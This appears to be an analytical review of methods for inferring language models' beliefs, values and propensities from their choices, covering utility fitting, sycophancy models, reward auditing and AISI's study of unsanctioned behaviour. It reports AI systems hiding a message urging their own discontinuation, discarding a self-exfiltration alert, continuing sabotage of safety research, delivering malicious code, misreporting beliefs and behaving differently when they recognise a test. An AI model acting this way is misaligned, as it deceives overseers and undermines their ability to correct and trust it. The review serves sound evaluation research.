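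A model can fail the first test by giving sincere but imprecise reports. Suppose it acts on a 20% probability of illness for some patients and 40% for others, but reports 30% for all of them. If it diagnoses the condition only in the second group, and its beliefs are accurate, the patients it diagnoses will be ill twice as often as the others. Its diagnoses then provide information about who is ill that its reports leave out.

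Smolin and Wilder allow for this by treating the stated probability as a noisy measurement of z. In a related test, they found that the decisions of highly capable models contained little information about the truth beyond z, less than 5% in relative terms. But they had inferred z from all 16 answers, including the decision under test, which makes the test easier to pass. Together, the results suggest that a strong model's stated probability is a good but inexact measurement of its belief.

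### Sincere reports, single decisions and stated payoffs

Using the stated probability to fix the scale of z assumes the report is sincere. Suppose a model reports 20% whenever it acts on a belief of 40%, and shifts its other reports by the same amount in log-odds. The method would predict its decisions just as accurately, but would place every threshold too low. If the model correctly followed a 33.3% rule, the method would estimate its threshold at about 16%.

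An evaluator who had stated the 33.3% rule would notice this discrepancy, but a model that reported its beliefs truthfully and applied the rule too loosely would produce the same one. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were close to the stated ones, so consistent misreporting seems unlikely in these domains. When the prompt states no rule, the evaluator has no stated threshold to compare with the model's, so a model that understates the risk of disease looks just like one that puts unusual weight on not missing it. This is the familiar trade-off between p and w.

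None of the three domains gave the language model an obvious reason to prefer one answer. Mythos 5 had such a reason, since believing that its targets were simulated allowed it to finish its task. Its reports may have been insincere or biased. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could pass their tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

A model's reports and actions can also diverge without any deception. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) used problems with known correct probabilities and costs. Training models only to choose the best action improved their actions without a corresponding improvement in their stated probabilities. After such training, the stated probability may no longer measure what guides the model's choices.

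Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared what three open models said during games with what probes decoded from the models' internal activity. In four of five comparisons, the probes identified hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, more accurately than the models' statements did. The researchers had trained the probes on the correct answers, so the probes show what information was available inside the network, but the network may not have used it. The models therefore may not have believed what the probes decoded.

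Smolin and Wilder tested only single decisions and left longer tasks to future work. Existing evidence suggests that a belief measured at the start of a task could soon be out of date. Sobotka and colleagues found that the beliefs they decoded drifted further from Bayes' rule over repeated rounds of a game. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models overreacted to new results, and the first result seemed to replace most of their prior beliefs. An evaluator of a long run would need to re-estimate z at several points.

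The decision prompts were also unusually explicit. In 12 of the 13, the model received a rule or payoffs and had to write its reasoning before answering. A rule to screen at 20% or above is practically an instruction to estimate a probability and compare it with 20%. Success on these prompts partly measures the ability to follow that procedure, and an agent deciding whether to take a forbidden shortcut gets no such instruction.

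Models don't always act on the payoffs they are given, either. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout explicit costs for diagnostic errors. The costs implied by the models' decisions usually moved towards the stated ones, but often stopped short or went too far, and sometimes moved the wrong way. Adding a probability to the prompt also made the models more likely to diagnose instead of deferring, even when the probability was the model's own earlier estimate. Asking a model for its belief just before it acts may therefore change the costs an evaluator is trying to infer.

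To apply Smolin and Wilder's method to the shortcut, an evaluator could write many scenarios with different evidence about whether the victim is real. The evaluator could then take separate samples from the same point in each scenario to ask for a probability, offer bets on whether the victim is real, and record whether the agent takes the shortcut. If one z predicted the bets well but barely predicted the shortcut, β for the shortcut would be close to zero. The agent would then have a measurable belief about the victim that had little influence on whether it took the shortcut. This could happen because the agent gives little weight to harm, or because it doesn't use the belief while working on the task.

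## Fitting goals and values to a language model's choices

In most of Smolin and Wilder's prompts, the language model was told the payoffs, and the researchers inferred its beliefs. Other researchers leave the payoffs out and try to infer what a language model values, or at least what it tends to do. They have used four quite different behavioural models:

| Behavioural model | What the researchers fit | Data | Free parameters |
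|---|---|---|---|
| Utility function | How much the language model values each of 500 outcomes, and how noisily | Choices between two outcomes | 998 |
| Polite speech | The weights on informing, pleasing and making a certain impression | Choices among eight remarks | 4 |
| Distribution over rewards | A weight for each feature of a text | Pairs of texts from before and after training | 2,048 for a small model |
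| Ideal band | A position on a scale such as risk aversion | Right and wrong answers to about 250 questions | 1 |

### A utility for every outcome

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world each would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question ten times with the outcomes in one order and ten times with the order reversed.

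Their formula is a random-utility model, in which the utility of an outcome varies from one choice to the next. It follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², so the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. If the means are 1.0 and 0.2 and the variances are 0.36 and 0.64, the language model chooses x in Φ(0.8) = 79% of cases. As with rewards, the zero point and the scale are arbitrary, which leaves 998 of the 1,000 parameters free. To estimate them, the researchers need about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs.

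The formula would fail for a language model without a stable ranking. Such a model might choose x over y, y over z and z over x. Coin flips would produce a cycle like this in a quarter of all triples, but the largest language models did so in fewer than 1%. In the conference version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues report that the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices on held-out pairs. When they fitted utilities to coin flips, the accuracy was 50.3%, so the 998 parameters can't produce good predictions from noise. The predictions were generally more accurate for more capable language models.

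These tests rule out random answers, but a language model that ranked outcomes by how cheerful their descriptions sounded would also pass. Evidence that the ranking guides other behaviour is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues asked language models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. The researchers also trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to give the same answers as a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new pairs rose from 73% to 91%, but the share of open-ended answers in which it named its highest-utility option fell from 37% to 30%.

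The fitted utilities also mix values with beliefs. The prompt presents each outcome as an observation and asks which "implied state of the world" is better, so a language model may prefer an observation because of what it suggests about the rest of the world. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the average utility of the individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances. This is sensible, but it means a low utility could reflect dislike of the outcome itself or a pessimistic belief about what it leads to.

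### Exchange rates between lives

The most disturbing results concern trade-offs between people. For each group, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives:

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b

They then calculated how many lives in one group had the same utility as one life in another. By this measure, roughly ten American lives had the same utility for GPT-4o as one Japanese life. Its own wellbeing also had a higher utility than that of a middle-class American.

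Small differences in utility can change these exchange rates a lot. If two groups have the same a, the exchange rate is e raised to the difference in b divided by a. With a = 0.3, a difference of 0.69 in b gives an exchange rate of 10, but half that difference gives only 3.2. Mazeika and colleagues removed a group from the analysis if its curve's mean squared error exceeded 0.05, which allows a typical error of up to 0.22 per point. With a = 0.3, an error of that size corresponds to a factor of about two in the number of lives. Errors at different values of N partly cancel, but the ranking of the groups is still better supported than the exchange rate of 10.

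The published rates also describe only the cases where the formula worked, because the paper removed the groups with a poor fit. The same applies to its results on patience. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and a larger sum later closely followed a hyperbolic discount curve, but the main analysis left out language models whose choices gave no consistent curve.

### Strong and weak preferences

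Critics doubt that such choices reveal stable values. In *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions*, Nottingham quotes Daniel Paleka's distinction between strong preferences, which persist across reasonable changes in context, wording and framing, and weak preferences, which are statistical tendencies that appear in averages over many trials but flip under different conditions. After a year of trying to extract utility functions from language models, Nottingham is less confident that such functions describe the models well.

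Nottingham argues partly that a language model's output is random even when the prompt and settings stay the same. This is not a strong objection, because random-utility models allow for noise. Dependence on context is a more serious problem. If a language model picks x in 90% of trials with one wording and 30% with another, the 60% average looks like a mild preference for x, even though the model clearly prefers y with the second wording.

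Nottingham suggests describing a language model by its states and the probabilities of moving between them. This would capture the effects of context, but it would overfit if every context counted as a separate state, just as fitting a separate shortcut rate for every scenario does. The accompanying practical advice, to start with a tightly restricted set of inputs and expand it gradually, is more useful.

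Mazeika and colleagues varied how they put the questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They used seven languages, typing errors, different phrasings and different labels for the options. They also placed the questions after long passages of unrelated software work. The fitted utilities from the different versions were highly correlated.

This is good evidence that the overall ranking is stable, but many individual preferences can reverse even when the correlation is high. If utilities follow a bell curve, about 10% of pairs will change order between two versions with a correlation of 0.95, and about 4.5% will at 0.99. Most reversals occur between outcomes with similar utilities, so a preference for curing a disease over an asteroid impact may be strong in Paleka's sense, while a preference for one nationality over another may be weak.

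The order of the options also affects a model's answers. When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way to express indifference when forced to choose. They average the answers across both orders, which turns "always A" into an even split, and found that the fitted utilities then predicted held-out choices much better.

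A position bias unrelated to indifference would also cancel in the average, so the improvement doesn't establish their interpretation. Averaging can also hide real preferences. Suppose a preference for x adds 0.5 to the number inside Φ, and a bias adds 1.5 in favour of whichever outcome is labelled "A". The language model then picks x in 98% of trials when x is "A" and 16% when x is "B". The average is 57%, but without the bias the rate would be 69%. An evaluator could avoid this error by fitting the bias as a separate parameter, since the two rates determine both the preference and the bias.

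An evaluator could find out which preferences are strong by fitting utilities to choices made under some wordings and predicting the choices made under a held-out wording, as Smolin and Wilder did with their framings. Predicting behaviour would be a harder test than predicting more answers of "A" or "B". *Do LLMs have desires* takes this approach, and the discussion of it mentions that utility had no detectable effect on behaviour, although harmful outcomes in the same prompts did. The models may have recognised the scenarios as fake, but their written reasoning rarely showed suspicion.

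### A model of polite speech

The utility function assigns a separate value to every outcome, whereas a cognitive model explains many choices with a few motives that psychologists have already studied in people. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of how people give feedback. For example, someone bakes a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it tasted. The person answering can be blunt, lie to be kind, or compromise by saying that it was "not amazing".

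The probability that the speaker makes remark u when the true rating is s is proportional to

exp(α(ω₁·informing + ω₂·pleasing + ω₃·impression))

Informing is the logarithm of the probability that a listener would infer the true rating from the remark. Pleasing is the average rating the listener would infer. Impression is the logarithm of the probability that the listener would think the speaker was striking a particular balance, φ, between being informative and being kind. At φ = 1 the speaker wants to seem entirely informative, and at φ = 0 entirely kind. The parameter α is the choice sensitivity, called β in the shortcut model. The three weights add up to one, so a change in their overall size can't offset a change in α.

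Suppose the speaker can say only "terrible" or "not amazing", and ω₃ is zero. A listener who hears "terrible" gives one star a probability of 80% and expects 1.2 stars on average. The figures for "not amazing" are 30% and 2.2 stars. If ω₁ = 0.6, ω₂ = 0.4 and α = 3, the speaker says "terrible" 64% of the time. Swapping the two weights lowers the rate to 35%.

Murthy and colleagues gave language models 13 such stories, with ten combinations of names for each, and let them choose among eight remarks. They used separate yes-or-no questions to measure what the remarks literally meant to each language model, so they didn't have to infer those meanings from its choices. They then estimated α, φ and the weights using Bayesian inference with a uniform prior.

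On held-out data, the fitted parameters had a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for parameters drawn at random. The improvement is statistically clear, but random parameters are easy to beat. If the error is averaged over the probabilities of individual remarks, 0.03 corresponds to a typical error of about 17 percentage points. The held-out data came from the same combinations of language model, prompt and framing as the rest. A more informative test would compare the fitted model's predictions with those of a version without the impression term, particularly on kinds of story the model was not fitted to.

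Changing the prompt provides a rough check on what the weights mean. When Murthy and colleagues told language models to be informative, the weight on informing was high and φ rose sharply. When they told them to make the listener feel good, φ fell sharply and the weight on informing also fell, but the main increase was in the weight on impression, not pleasing. Language models reacted to these instructions much more strongly than people did, whose φ was 0.49 with the informative goal and 0.37 with the social goal.

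Murthy and colleagues suggest that the pattern after the instruction to be kind is characteristic of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They describe a sycophantic speaker as wanting to seem kind without giving much weight to informing or actually pleasing the listener. That is possible, but wanting to please and wanting to seem kind often favour the same remarks, so the data may not separate the two weights well. A parameter recovery test would show whether the weights can be separated, but Murthy and colleagues don't report one. They acknowledge that a model this complex may make reliable inference difficult, and propose applying it to language models deliberately trained to be sycophantic.

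The results on reasoning are also hard to interpret. φ was 0.23 higher on average with a small reasoning budget than with none, which suggests that reasoning makes language models give more weight to seeming informative. However, this comparison was between different models, such as o4-mini with reasoning and GPT-4o without. The comparison between low and medium budgets used the same models and found no significant difference in φ.

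The training experiments were better controlled. Murthy and colleagues trained two small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, on every combination of two feedback datasets and two algorithms. Most of the change in the weights happened in the first quarter of training. A dataset designed to reward truthfulness and following instructions led to more weight on informing than one that emphasised harmlessness, but the choice of starting model generally mattered more. Qwen kept a higher weight on informing than Llama under both datasets and both algorithms.

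### A distribution over rewards

Many rewards fit the same behaviour, so a method that returns only one can give false confidence. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) instead use Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates a probability distribution over rewards. They train a copy of a language model to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier's score as the reward. The original and the copy then continue the same prompts, and the method has to infer from the paired texts what the training rewarded. The experiment is a planted-preference test because the researchers already know the answer.

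The reward is a weighted sum of numbers that describe the text:

R = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + …

The x values come from the language model's internal representation of the text, which has 2,048 numbers for Llama-3.2-1B. The probability that the trained version's text is better than the original's is σ(c(R_trained − R_original)), where c is a constant the researchers set in advance. The trained version never chose between the two texts. The fitted reward therefore describes the difference that training made, and an evaluator needs a copy of the model from before training to use this procedure.

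The inferred reward ranked the trained version's text higher in 75% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 77% for the larger Llama-3.1-8B. When training rewarded helpfulness instead, both figures were about 73%.

Bou and colleagues also divided the data into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They measured the remaining uncertainty by summing the logarithms of the variances of all the weights, which here gives the log-determinant. It was −196 with a single round of inference and −897 with five, while accuracy on pairs was almost the same (76.0% and 75.2%). They conclude that the sequential method made the reward much more identifiable.

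Because the change is spread over 2,048 weights, the standard deviation of a typical weight fell by only about 16%. A narrower posterior also isn't necessarily more accurate. Even if the pairs were random, more data would narrow the posterior around weights of zero. Exact Bayesian inference gives the same answer whether the data arrive in one batch or five, so if both analyses used all the pairs, the difference between their results came from the approximation.

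Another weakness of the approximation is that it treats the weights as independent. Suppose two features always have the same value, and each weight starts with a standard deviation of 1. If the data determine the sum of the two weights to within about 0.1, each weight on its own still has a standard deviation of 0.71, because an increase in one can offset a decrease in the other. The approximation would give 0.10, which would hide the same ambiguity as the one between w and p.

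The uncertainty estimates are still useful as a warning. When Bou and colleagues added irrelevant keywords to some prompts, the variance of the reward scored 0.86 to 0.88 at distinguishing the affected texts from the others, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. The toxicity score scored only about 0.55 to 0.58. They also found that the variance was almost perfectly correlated with how unusual a text was (r = 0.989), but this follows largely from the formula, because uncertainty about the weights in a weighted sum matters more when the features are far from their average values.

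The most convincing check was to train the original language model again, using the inferred reward. The model trained with the first round's reward produced fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words but make no sense. When trained with rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text, and its toxicity fell about as much as it had with the original classifier. This test is harder than ranking pairs because training pushes the model towards high-scoring texts, which exposes errors in the reward that ordinary texts would not reveal. The results show that the later rewards are good enough to reproduce the behaviour, although other rewards might do so too.

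Bou and colleagues list the linear formula, the fixed features and the small to medium-sized language models as limitations. The planted objective was also simple, which limits what the success shows about natural goals.

### Too little and too much of a tendency

Item response theory, which test designers use to score exams, models the chance of a correct answer as σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the ability of the person taking the test, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the chance rises with ability. More ability always helps, but more caution may not. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore give each question an ideal band, from a lower limit l to an upper limit u:

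P(correct) = A·σ(a′(θ − l))·σ(a′(u − θ))

In this formula θ is a propensity, such as risk aversion. If r is half the width of the band, then a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 and A = 1/σ(a′r)². These adjustments make the chance of success exactly 1 in the middle of the band and close to one half at its limits, however narrow the band is.

One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the 50% chance of $30 is best. A reckless agent would choose the $500 gamble and a timid one the certain $10. The band runs from −3 to 1, so if a = 1, an agent at −1 always answers correctly, an agent at 1 does so 54% of the time, and an agent at 2 only 17% of the time.

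Another language model, GPT-4.1, assigns the bands by following a written rubric, without using the answers of the language model under test. Only θ has to be fitted, so this is the easiest of the four models to refute. If a language model failed on questions whose bands contained its θ and succeeded on the others, no other value of θ would make the formula fit. But the estimate of θ depends on GPT-4.1's judgement, since placing every band one unit too high would raise the estimate by one unit.

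Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate parameter recovery with a simulated agent whose true propensity was −1.5. Their method estimated it as −1.514 from 1,000 questions. They then tested 12 language models on four propensities: preferring red to blue, risk aversion, introversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. For each propensity, they wrote system prompts to push the language model towards seven levels, from −3 to 3. In most cases, the correlation between the intended level and the fitted θ was at least 0.9, but for one small version of Qwen 3 it was 0.41 for risk aversion and 0.30 for introversion. A low correlation could mean that the measurement failed or that the prompts didn't shift the language model's propensity as intended.

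The fit failed when a prompt told OpenAI's o1 to be extremely reluctant to answer. The model's estimated propensity θ was −13.68, with an error of plus or minus 393. This can happen when a language model gets almost everything wrong. If θ is far below every band, the formula predicts failure on every question, and lowering θ further doesn't change the predictions, so θ is not practically identifiable.

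Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained a statistical predictor to forecast which questions a language model would answer correctly, using ratings of how much each question demands of 18 abilities. They then added ratings for propensities and measured the change in AUROC, which is the probability that the predictor ranks a question the language model got right above one it got wrong. On six existing benchmarks, the added ratings made no significant difference when the predictor had been trained on other questions from the same benchmark (+0.0015). When they held out a whole benchmark from training, AUROC rose by 0.019 on average, with increases for 10 of the 12 language models.

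This gain is small but probably real, and holding out whole benchmarks is a better test than a random split. But the result doesn't directly test the fitted propensities, because the predictor received ratings of the questions, not the language model's θ. It shows that the rubrics capture something useful about the questions. To test θ, the researchers could put the θ fitted on their own questions into the ideal-band formula, along with the band of each new question, and compare the predictions with the model's answers.

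### Goals and tendencies

Only the ideal-band model involves no claim about goals. A high θ for risk aversion summarises which questions a language model gets wrong. It would be equally accurate whether the language model wanted to avoid losses, had picked up cautious habits from its training data, or was following a system prompt, and predicting errors doesn't require knowing which.

A utility function attributes goals, because it explains a choice by the value of its expected result. The attribution is more plausible if a language model values things as means to an end. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with 20 small scenarios, such as working hard and perhaps getting a promotion. Each scenario had two starting situations and two possible endings, and specified how likely each start was to lead to each ending. In larger models, the utilities of the starting situations were closer to what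 the endings' utilities and probabilities implied. The match was much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely. If a model merely preferred pleasant descriptions, there would be no reason for its utilities to fit the realistic probabilities so closely, though it might have learned from human writing that hard work sounds nearly as good as promotion.

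The weights in the polite-speech model also describe goals, since they concern a remark's effect on a listener. An evaluator could test whether a language model pursues that effect by changing what the listener knows. If the baker already knows that the cake deserves one star, a speaker who was blunt only to inform the baker would have no reason to be blunt, while a speaker with a blunt style would still be blunt.

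The reward in *The Alignment Auditor* is a goal in a more limited sense. Bou and colleagues describe their method as a way to verify what language models are trying to achieve, but the retraining test shows only that optimising the inferred reward produces the behaviour. A language model can acquire a behaviour this way without representing the reward or pursuing it. The copy they trained to avoid toxic text may have the goal of being inoffensive, or it may have become less likely to produce certain words. To distinguish these, an evaluator would need a case where text without those words still offends, such as a polite sentence that a particular reader would find deeply insulting.

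## What is fixed in an AI system and what still varies

Kułakowski and colleagues based their warning on the premise that researchers can rarely fix the parameters of a model of minds. That premise needs testing again for AI systems, which stay fixed in ways that people don't. An evaluator could try the polite insult a thousand times on the same network, which no psychologist can do with a person.

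### What fixed weights make possible

A released model's weights stay the same until someone replaces them, so an evaluator can combine runs from March with runs from September. This removes drift, the obstacle that worried Kułakowski and colleagues most, but it does so completely only for an evaluator who has a copy of the weights. Anyone using the model through a company's service depends on the company to keep serving the same version with the same hidden instructions.

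Repeated runs help with practical identifiability. Each run starts with no memory of the others, and the error in an estimated rate shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Repetition also separates noise from causes that a behavioural model leaves out. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 versions of a test once each, and the agent takes the shortcut in 50 of them. The agent may choose at random with even odds every time, or it may always take the shortcut in half the versions and never in the other half. Thirty runs of each version would distinguish these cases. But repetition can't separate w from p.

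The evaluator writes everything the system sees, and so can change one sentence of the prompt and leave the rest alone. This removes confounding, such as when a severe harm always appears with an explicit prohibition. It also produces new kinds of observation, which can make a structurally unidentifiable parameter identifiable.

An evaluator can test identical copies of an AI system, which removes differences between subjects. In a drug trial, no patient can both take the drug and go without it, so researchers compare different patients and rely on large numbers to even out the differences. Two copies of a network with the same context differ only in the randomness of their sampling. If the evaluator tells one set of copies that the victim in a test scenario is real but doesn't tell the other set, no difference in character can explain the result. The evaluator can also ask one copy about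 its beliefs without influencing the copy that acts.

### Twelve factors in eleven environments

Researchers at AISI used these advantages on a large scale in *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026). They gave 23 language models from four companies opportunities for "unsanctioned behaviour", meaning actions a model takes on its own that violate norms or people's intentions. They avoided the word "misaligned" because it suggests that different values caused the behaviour. In one environment, an assistant sorts a chief executive's messages and can hide one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. In another, a spam filter can discard a security alert about an AI system copying itself out of its developer's network.

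The team built 11 environments from six basic scenarios and varied 12 factors in them, except in a few cases where a factor didn't fit the environment. They called six of the factors strategic because these affect whether the behaviour would serve an agent's goals.

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the system has a stated goal | Instructions about avoiding misaligned behaviour |
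| Whether that goal conflicts with people's goals | Instructions to act independently or consult people |
| Whether the system faces replacement or another threat | Instructions on how to reason |
| Whether people will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether the unsanctioned action would work | Date of the scenario |
| Whether its reasoning is private | Label for its written reasoning |

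For each run, a program drew the setting of every factor at random, independently of the others. The team collected 628,653 runs, and an AI judge classed 132,669 of them (21%) as unsanctioned. They then fitted a logistic regression:

P(unsanctioned) = σ(b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂))

F₁ to F₁₂ are the settings of the factors, and each c assigns a number to each setting. The baseline b differs for every pair of model and environment. If b is −3 and the other terms are zero, the rate is about 5%. A setting that adds 0.69 doubles the odds and raises the rate to about 9%. The same 0.69 would raise a rate from 50% to 67%. The team preferred odds to percentage points because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change in behaviour than a rise from 50% to 54%.

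They fitted the numbers by Bayesian inference, using software based on *HiBayES*, a framework that Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues designed for evaluations in which the data come in nested groups. None of the fitted numbers represents a goal or a belief. For example, the number for goal conflict measures how much a conflict changes the odds, whatever the reason for the change.

### Strategic factors and the effect of success

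To compare the two groups of factors, the team averaged how much each group improved the log-likelihood alone and when added to the other group. Suppose the strategic factors alone improve it by 60, the non-strategic factors alone by 50, and all 12 together by 100. Adding the strategic factors to the non-strategic ones then improves it by 50, so the strategic factors contribute 55 on average, or 55% of the total. In the real data, the strategic share averaged slightly over half and was between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data. It showed no clear trend as models became more capable.

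The strategic share depends on which factors the team chose and how forcefully the text presented them, so a share of one half doesn't mean that the models behaved half strategically. Järviniemi and colleagues are unsure whether one half is high or low. They also didn't correct for the number of parameters. The strategic factors have 13 free effects and the others have 28, so a correction would probably raise the strategic share a little.

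Whether misbehaviour depends on its chance of success is more direct evidence about goals. An agent that misbehaves to achieve something should do so less when the attempt can't work, for example because people will check its emails before they go out. The team found only small effects of this kind, which they take as some evidence that the consequences of an action affect the models' behaviour less than vivid features of the story do.

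If a system's behaviour changes little when the text says an action would fail, the system may give little weight to consequences, or it may not have noticed the statement. The text usually mentioned success or failure briefly, while threats and conflicts often took up several paragraphs. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4 dismissed a message urging its employer to cancel a wider rollout of the assistant. It reasoned that the message would reach the chief executive anyway, although its instructions said that dismissed messages were hidden from him and that he rarely looked through them. The team can't tell whether the model was confused, gave a reason that wasn't the real one, or meant to mislead anyone reading its reasoning.

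Goal conflict seemed to matter more, and more capable models seemed more sensitive to it. Much of this came from one environment, in which a user asks an assistant to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. When the purchase involved a goal conflict, recent Claude models often asked the user to confirm before sending anything, but they almost never did so without a conflict. The judge counted asking as unsanctioned because time was short, though it may be what a careful assistant should do. When the team removed this environment and three other ambiguous ones, the effect of goal conflict became much smaller in the more capable half of the models.

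The team also ran the same configurations 30 times each, for a few pairs of model and environment, to estimate how much of the behaviour was chance and how much was predictable. A regression on the 12 factors and details specific to each environment explained, on average, roughly half of the predictable part. The regression on the 12 factors alone often explained much less. These estimates are rough (one came out above 100%), but adding up the separate effects of every setting still leaves a lot of predictable behaviour unexplained.

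### Circular analysis

The first versions of the tests typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the team had to revise the environments until some appeared. Such revision can lead to circular analysis, in which researchers attribute the misbehaviour to a factor that was present while they tuned the test to produce it.

Suppose a threat of replacement has no effect on a system, which misbehaves in 4% of runs with or without one. An evaluator who expects self-preservation writes 20 versions of a scenario, all containing the threat, and runs each 50 times. By chance alone, the system will typically misbehave in about 10% of runs of the worst version. The evaluator keeps that version, deletes the threat, runs it again and finds 4%, so the threat appears to have more than doubled the rate.

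Running the chosen version again, with the threat still in it, would reveal that mistake but not a subtler one, which can arise when the chosen wording produces the behaviour only in combination with the rest of the scenario. Almost any change, even a new date, would then lower the rate, and an evaluator who tested only removing the threat would wrongly attribute the behaviour to self-preservation.

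Järviniemi and colleagues took two precautions. They tested their revisions on randomly drawn combinations of the factors, and looked for changes that raised the average rate rather than the rate in the case they expected to be worst. They also picked the model for these trials at random, because tuning a test on one model would make that model look worse than the others.

The protection is incomplete because the team didn't draw all settings equally often. A goal conflict was present in 75% of the draws, and the action would have worked in 85%, so the revisions were more likely to be tailored to those cases. If this mattered, it would have exaggerated the effects of conflict and success. The effect of success was small anyway, so circular analysis probably doesn't explain it. The precautions also don't make the environments natural, because the team had optimised all 11 to produce unsanctioned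 behaviour. They say it is unclear how well the results carry over to ordinary use.

### A fixed network with shifting goals and beliefs

With the same model weights, Claude Opus 4.1 took unsanctioned action in 78% of runs in one version of an office email scenario and in 2% of runs in another. The two versions involved different acts and different temptations, so a single goal weight might in principle explain both rates, but the fixed model weights don't guarantee that it would.

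An AI system's beliefs can change within a single run. Järviniemi and colleagues found that as Mythos 5 worked on its task, it answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. Smolin and Wilder found that separate instances can also reason their way to different beliefs about the same case. Weak preferences can flip with the wording of a question.

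In *Propensity Inference*, rephrasing the user's instructions had practically no effect, while changes relevant to the task, such as how serious an incident had to be before the system should report it, had large effects. This is roughly what one would hope for from a system whose behaviour depends on its situation.

The network's weights fix a rule that turns everything in the context into probabilities for the next piece of text. Goal weights (w) and degrees of belief (p) summarise that rule over some range of contexts, so their values can differ between ranges even if the network stays the same. The premise that parameters can rarely be fixed therefore still applies to w and p, but less severely than to societies, which a researcher can't measure again as they were before they changed. An evaluator can restore an old context to recover the old value, and can map how the value changes between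 contexts.

Findings about one version of a model may not apply to the next. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a test in which a model resumes a task that it appears to have already begun to sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. In the 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios from the Mythos 5 investigation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, but GPT-5.6 Sol did in 7% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rate for Anthropic's models fell sharply after Mythos 5.

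A new version can also behave much like the old one. *Propensity Inference* included both a preview and the final release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their rates of unsanctioned behaviour were within about five percentage points of each other in all 11 environments. Evaluators can't assume such similarity, but they can check for it by rerunning the old tests.

### A subject without a population

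Social scientists study many similar minds, an advantage that evaluators of AI systems lack. Suppose earlier studies show that people's values of w have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If one person's own choices give an estimate of 3 with a standard error of 1, the sensible combined estimate is about 1.2, because a true value of 3 would be extraordinary. For a new AI model, the standard deviation might be 3 instead of 0.3. The combined estimate would then be 2.8, so the evaluator would learn almost nothing from the other models.

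The 23 models in *Propensity Inference* come from four companies, and models from one company often resemble each other more than they resemble the rest, so the 23 don't form a population in this sense. Adding irrelevant material made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's less, and made almost no difference to Google's. An average over all 23 would describe none of these families and would give no reliable range for a model from a fifth company.

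More runs don't help here, since a million runs of one model are still observations of one subject. Likewise, many runs in one environment are still observations of one environment. Järviniemi and colleagues describe a better analysis, in which each model has a general sensitivity to a factor and its sensitivity in any one environment varies around that. A large sample from one environment would then count as a single data point about the general sensitivity. They didn't use this analysis because it needed many more environments than they could build. It would prevent an evaluator from mistakenly reporting a narrow interval for a goal weight based on one well-sampled test.

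### When the system recognises the test

People also behave differently when they know that someone is studying them. With AI systems the problem may be worse, because evaluators usually invent the whole situation, and a system may notice. Evaluation awareness is a system's recognition, stated or not, that it is in a test. It can bias a fitted model without spoiling the fit. Let t be the degree to which the agent believes that it is in a test, and v how much that belief counts against the shortcut:

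P(shortcut) = σ(β(g − w·p·h − v·t))

Suppose β = 2 and w·p = 0.576, as in the original example, and v·t is 0.3 in every test and zero in ordinary use. With g and h both 1, the agent takes the shortcut in 56% of test runs but 70% of ordinary ones. An evaluator who leaves out the new term and varies the harm will still see a perfectly straight line and conclude that β = 1.4 and w·p = 0.82. The agent's caution about tests will look like extra concern for victims. Held-out tests won't reveal the error if the agent recognises them as tests equally well.

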